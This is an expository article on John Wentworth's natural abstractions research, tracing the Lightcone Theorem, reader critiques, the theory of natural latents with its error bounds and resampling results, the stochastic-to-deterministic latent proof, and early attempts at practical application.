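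The reader accepted the comparison but still saw the theorem as a nice concrete example for trying out techniques, and decided to wait for later posts. Another reader replied that the programme needed a concrete example, since one of its main questions is what structure an environment must have before anyone can define natural abstractions in it. Both had a point, because the theorem provides a finite setting with a well-defined Λ, which the earlier work lacked, but does not explain why Λ should resemble any human concept.

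### Arbitrary boundaries

The second reader objected that the theorem groups variables by distance alone, so a modeller may draw the regions anywhere as long as they are far enough apart. If the boundaries are arbitrary, different minds might arrive at different abstractions. Wentworth said he expected different boundaries to yield approximately the same Λ, perhaps under conditions such as a large T.

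The exact Λ depends on the sampler but not on the regions, which matter only when one tries to store Λ efficiently. If the sampler redraws the even sites of the nine-variable chain first, Λ depends only on the odd starting values. Two modellers who differ only in which sites they redraw first would therefore have exact summaries with no site in common. Both could still recover nearly the same weighted average of the chain, so Wentworth's expectation is reasonable for approximate summaries, but it needs a theory of approximation, which he did not yet have.

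The reader further argued that each abstraction ought to correspond to particular low-level variables, as "tree" does to certain atoms, so there should be a correct way to draw the boundaries. Wentworth answered that Λ is the "whole bag of abstractions (at a certain scale), unfactored", and that he had a separate account of how to divide it. Without that account, Λ might contain both the speed and the temperature of a gear, but there would be no reason to prefer those two quantities to two mixtures of them. The Lightcone Theorem didn't pick out discrete concepts, and Chan, Lang and Jenner had already noted in *Natural Abstractions* that none of the earlier theorems did.

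The same reader asked how the model could track an object as it changes. The sampler copies the same graph at every step, but people move, acquire new neighbours, and are born. If a rule defines Alice a moment from now as whatever her present state largely determines, it might also count her newborn child as Alice.

### Speed limits and real systems

In quantum many-body physics, influence usually spreads more slowly than the maximum speed, which suggests one way to strengthen the theorem. The actual speed depends on the state of the system. *Quantum scrambling and state dependence of the butterfly velocity* (Han and Hartnoll, 2019) found different speeds at high and low temperatures in a simulated chain of quantum spins. Influence in a Gibbs sampler also tends to travel much less than one edge per step, so an approximate theorem could allow much narrower gaps between regions. Wentworth told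 a reader that phase transitions, the points at which long-range behaviour changes abruptly, were on his list of things to reinvent.

The later critic who cited the theorem's obviousness was commenting on *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue in which a grant evaluator questioned Wentworth about his work. The prose had led the critic to expect useful concepts, but they found only random variables and causal diagrams. They contrasted this with experiments on language models by the AI company Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety that had located concepts such as "Arabic" and "truth-telling" inside the networks. They asked for any sign that Wentworth's methods could identify the abstractions a model such as GPT-2 uses.

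The complaint was fair for the Lightcone programme, which required a graph of variables chosen in advance and offered no practical way to compute Λ for a network of any size. In the dialogue, Wentworth said that he did intend to look for suitable latents inside neural networks and to build simple products to check his theory against reality. He expected more useful feedback from products than from publication, since almost nobody had usefully built on his technical posts. By then he was working from a newer result, whose conditions need only hold approximately.

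## Natural latents: what replaced the theorem and what survived of it

At the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell published the theory of natural latents, which needs neither a sampler nor a graph. It starts with two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated chunks of a gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
2. Redundancy: either part alone gives the same information about Λ as both together.

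For a gas at equilibrium, temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives almost the same reading in either chunk, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

This version is called a stochastic natural latent, because Λ may include irrelevant noise. For example, temperature together with an unrelated coin toss still qualifies. In a deterministic natural latent, each part alone must determine Λ. This stricter redundancy condition excludes the coin toss and makes the proofs much shorter.

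### Measuring the error

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, measure how badly a latent fails a condition by KL divergence, another name for relative entropy. If P is the true distribution and Q is the distribution that would satisfy the condition,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record draws from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For example, if P describes two fair coins that agree 90 per cent of the time and Q treats them as independent, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

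For mediation, the error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the two parts still share once Λ is known. For deterministic redundancy, it is H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains once part i is known.

The chain of nine variables shows the benefit. When neighbours agree 99.9 per cent of the time, the exact Λ of the Lightcone programme takes 16 values, although a single bit would be an adequate summary. In the new theory, X₁ can be sites 1 to 4, X₂ can be sites 6 to 9, and the latent can be the value of site 5. Mediation is exact, because site 5 is a Markov blanket, and each redundancy error is only 0.011 bits. If neighbours agree just 90 per cent of the time, each redundancy error rises to 0.47 bits, nearly half the information in site 5, so the value of site 5 is no longer a good natural latent.

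### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying deterministic redundancy. That is, if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and X₁ and X₂ each determine a second latent Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′.

1. By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
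3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. Λ therefore fixes the value of Λ′.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a July 2024 post, compares Λ to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Information present at both ends must have come through the pipe.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up. Let ε be the mediation error and ε₁ and ε₂ the two redundancy errors. Then

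H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + ε₁ + ε₂.

This holds because the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is the sum of two parts, one that X₁ would remove and one that would remain. The remaining part is at most ε₁. The part X₁ would remove is at most ε + ε₂, because X₁ and X₂ share at most ε bits given Λ, and Λ′ contains at most ε₂ bits that X₂ does not.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the theorem applies to it twice. Every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant latent, which makes it the largest redundant latent. In the gas, the paths of all the molecules between the two chunks form a mediator, and they contain the temperature along with much other detail. Whether the gas is above 50°C is a redundant latent, and the temperature determines it. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they contain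 the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the majority result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, since the two batches are independent given the bias. The median is approximately redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Most of this comes from the roughly 6 per cent of cases where the bias is within 0.03 of one half and the median is close to a toss-up.

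With the same error allowed for each batch, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two errors is zero and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so even the looser bound is within a factor of three.

### Translation between two minds

The earlier theorems described information in the world and left open how it would affect the concepts of different minds. Wentworth and Lorell now consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent will determine hers, whichever mediator he uses.

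The main theorem gives her that guarantee if her latent is natural, and no other latent provides it. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. X₁ and X₂ must therefore each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

This is the clearest connection yet between Wentworth's mathematics and his original hope that humans and AI systems will share concepts. But the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. It also concerns only the information in their latents, so translating one latent into the other could still be impractically hard.

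Natural latents don't always exist, either. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because neither flip gives a precise estimate of the bias. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either one, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). This is the same kind of deterministic constraint that appears in the limit of the Telephone Theorem, and it makes some combinations of X₁ and X₂ impossible. If every combination can occur, the only possible exact natural latent is an empty one, which exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent.

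### What remained of the Lightcone Theorem

The natural latents framework does not use the Lightcone programme's graph distance, number of steps T, or eigendecomposition. It keeps independence given a latent and brings back redundancy from Wentworth's 2022 account. His hope that systems take a maximum-entropy form given their abstractions became a conjecture. The standard method of proof requires every combination of values to have positive probability, which a non-trivial exact natural latent rules out.

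The Lightcone Theorem still fits into the new theory, where it supplies a mediator for any graphical model. Regions at least 2T apart are independent given X⁰, so X⁰ is a mediator, and by the main theorem it determines any natural latent those regions have. But X⁰ is usually far too large to serve as a concept. Redundancy gave Wentworth a test for the smallest mediator.

One example in *Natural Latents* is a version of X⁰ and Xᵀ. A random process runs for T steps, almost certainly conserving one component of its state and thoroughly scrambling the other. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. For the stick with 10,000 measurements, the average measurement is such a component over 50 rounds of resampling, but not over five million.

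Wentworth seems to have abandoned the Lightcone Theorem, but he doesn't seem to have explained why. The abandonment is an inference from the theorem's absence from *Natural Latents*, his annual research updates for 2024 and 2025, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, the 2024 post closest to it in method. The most likely reason is the difficulty of handling approximation. At the end of 2024 he wrote that this had been the biggest problem with his mathematics before natural latents, and that they had "basically solved" it.

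### Resampling every variable once

The main theorem can be used to test a proposed latent, but not to find one. At the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a single round of resampling would produce one. Each variable Xᵢ gets a new value X′ᵢ, drawn from its distribution given the original values of all the others, and the full set of new values, X′, is the latent. The Lightcone sampler could not redraw neighbours together, because that would have changed the overall distribution. Here they can be redrawn together, because X′ only has to be a good summary of X and need not follow the same distribution.

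For example, suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ each consist of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To redraw X₁, one draws a plausible bias given the 1,000 rolls in X₂ and X₃, then generates 500 new rolls with that bias. After doing the same for X₂ and X₃, one can estimate the bias from the 1,500 new rolls but can learn almost nothing else from them about the original rolls.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* proves the conjecture for three or more variables under strong redundancy, which requires any single variable to give about the same information about the latent as all of them together. The 2023 theory had required this only of all the variables except one. The first half of the proof shows that if X′ satisfies strong redundancy, it also satisfies mediation:

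1. Given the other variables, Xᵢ and X′ᵢ are two independent draws from the same distribution, so one can swap them without changing any probabilities.
2. By strong redundancy, X′ᵢ is independent of the other variables given Xᵢ.
3. After the swap, this becomes the statement that Xᵢ is independent of the other variables given X′ᵢ, so X′ mediates.

The second half shows that X′ satisfies strong redundancy whenever some natural latent Λ exists. Any one variable gives nearly all the information about Λ that the whole system gives, and the other variables are independent given Λ. Any two other variables are therefore approximately independent given that one, which is why the proof needs at least three variables. It follows that X′ still satisfies the weaker form of redundancy, with any one variable left out. An argument like the main theorem's then shows that Λ captures nearly all the information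 X gives about X′. Since each variable gives nearly as much information about Λ as the whole system does, the same is true for X′.

The resulting bound on the error of X′ is nine times one of Λ's errors plus seven times the other. The authors found these coefficients unaesthetic and expected a proof for two variables to improve them. They also checked the result numerically on 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The error of X′ on strong redundancy was 2.131 bits, slightly better than the 2.139 bits for the quantity itself. This was an easy test, since the bound allowed an error several times larger. Neither latent satisfies strong redundancy well, because a single measurement is much less informative than all 24.

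Grouping variables into two or three large chunks usually gives much better results. A summary can also be too precise to be a natural latent. For 1,000 die rolls, the exact frequency of each face fails even the weaker condition, because someone who knows the frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last one. A bias drawn at random from the range the rolls make plausible has just enough noise to prevent this.

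When a reader asked how the method might apply to a large language model such as Llama, a co-author replied that people would typically find a candidate latent by any available method, then test it against the two conditions. Resampling is mainly useful for showing that no better latent exists. The co-author had until recently seen calculating latents as its central use.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

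Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, because one can look for three variables where conditioning on any one makes the other two independent. The theorems about deterministic natural latents are simpler, and these latents are unique up to relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one does too.

One reader gave the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs up at certain temperatures and a person who gets goose pimples at nearly the same ones. Temperature is then an approximate stochastic latent. Neither sign is enough to work out the exact temperature, but someone who sees either one learns about as much about it as someone who sees both. Whether the temperature is one that fogs the mirror is a deterministic latent.

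In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a general proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. They then worked on the problem for most of four months and announced their own proof that August in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. According to the proof, the deterministic latent's error would be at most about nine times the stochastic one's. Wentworth and Lorell expected the theorem to underlie nearly all their later work on natural latents.

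*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to improve the constant and, after about 20 hours, found a fatal flaw in the proof. The proof began by redrawing the latent given only one of the variables, on the assumption that this increased the errors by a limited factor. With Lorell's help, they found cases where the increase has no limit. The flaw did not affect the translation theorem, because that theorem uses the deterministic definition from the start.

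Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In extensive searches over small systems, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They couldn't find a general proof, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with frontier language models, Lorell published a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other contributors, also using AI models, reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, the lowest reported so far. One of them extended the theorem to any number of variables, with a bound that depends on the number of variables.

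The size of the constant matters in practice. For a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits, the original constant allows a deterministic error of 1.8 bits, which is no guarantee for many latents, while a constant of 96 allows about 0.1 bits. The true value is at least 1.948 and may be close to 2. That lower bound is slightly above the worst case that Harwood and Gillen found. Lorell is also looking for a simpler proof, and has described the existing one as unfit to write out in prose.

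The theorem has to compare total errors. One contributor hoped for a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent would do at least as well on mediation with only a limited increase in redundancy error, but the AI model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y an unreliable copy of it. A stochastic latent that reveals X one time in a thousand, and is otherwise blank, improves mediation slightly and adds a tiny redundancy error. A deterministic latent must either ignore the coin, which doesn't improve mediation at all, or add at least a thousand times as much redundancy error.

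### From theory to practice

*The Plan* (2023), Wentworth's account of his research strategy that year, divides the work into two parts. The first is to determine which structures in the world are natural abstractions, using natural latents as the tool. The second is to determine which structures inside a trained mind represent those abstractions. He hoped that a single theorem would eventually connect the two.

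Wentworth and Lorell tried to reach an application quickly. For three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024, they worked on an image editor that would change natural latents inside an image-generating network, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. They chose the quickest method at every step, expecting to learn something useful even if the project failed. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little. Wentworth judged the results about as good as those of his earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits, where he had been content to move anything in any natural way. He later called the project "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

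In his update to *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) lists the Telephone Theorem and natural latents as the main established results about abstractions in the world. He also describes progress on dividing a summary into separate concepts, which the Lightcone programme had not done. In an electronic circuit, for instance, one can pick out individual wires and transistors by looking for components of the overall summary that are natural latents over particular chunks of the system.

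Wentworth still didn't know how to represent a summary efficiently, which was one of the two large gaps in the Lightcone programme. He also didn't know what laws relate the summaries to one another, or how to generate realistic fine detail from a summary, even for a small region. Generating that detail requires first generating a realistic boundary for the region, and the Lightcone sampler had avoided this difficulty only by starting from a complete state that was already realistic. By 2025 his main focus had moved from natural latents to finding what should come next.

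A commenter on the 2025 update objected that the theory was "lumping together" very different kinds of concept, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree". They said linguists teach this distinction in introductory courses. They thought Wentworth had generalized too soon from a few examples and should first study many particular words in detail. Another commenter compared the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy.

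The definition treats single objects and kinds alike, since X₁ and X₂ can be two patches of one gear or two large groups of trees. This generality helps the translation theorem, which holds whatever the parts are. But the definition doesn't explain why people think of a gear as one thing that persists through time and of "tree" as a kind with many members. Someone searching a neural network for human concepts would need to know which of the two they had found.
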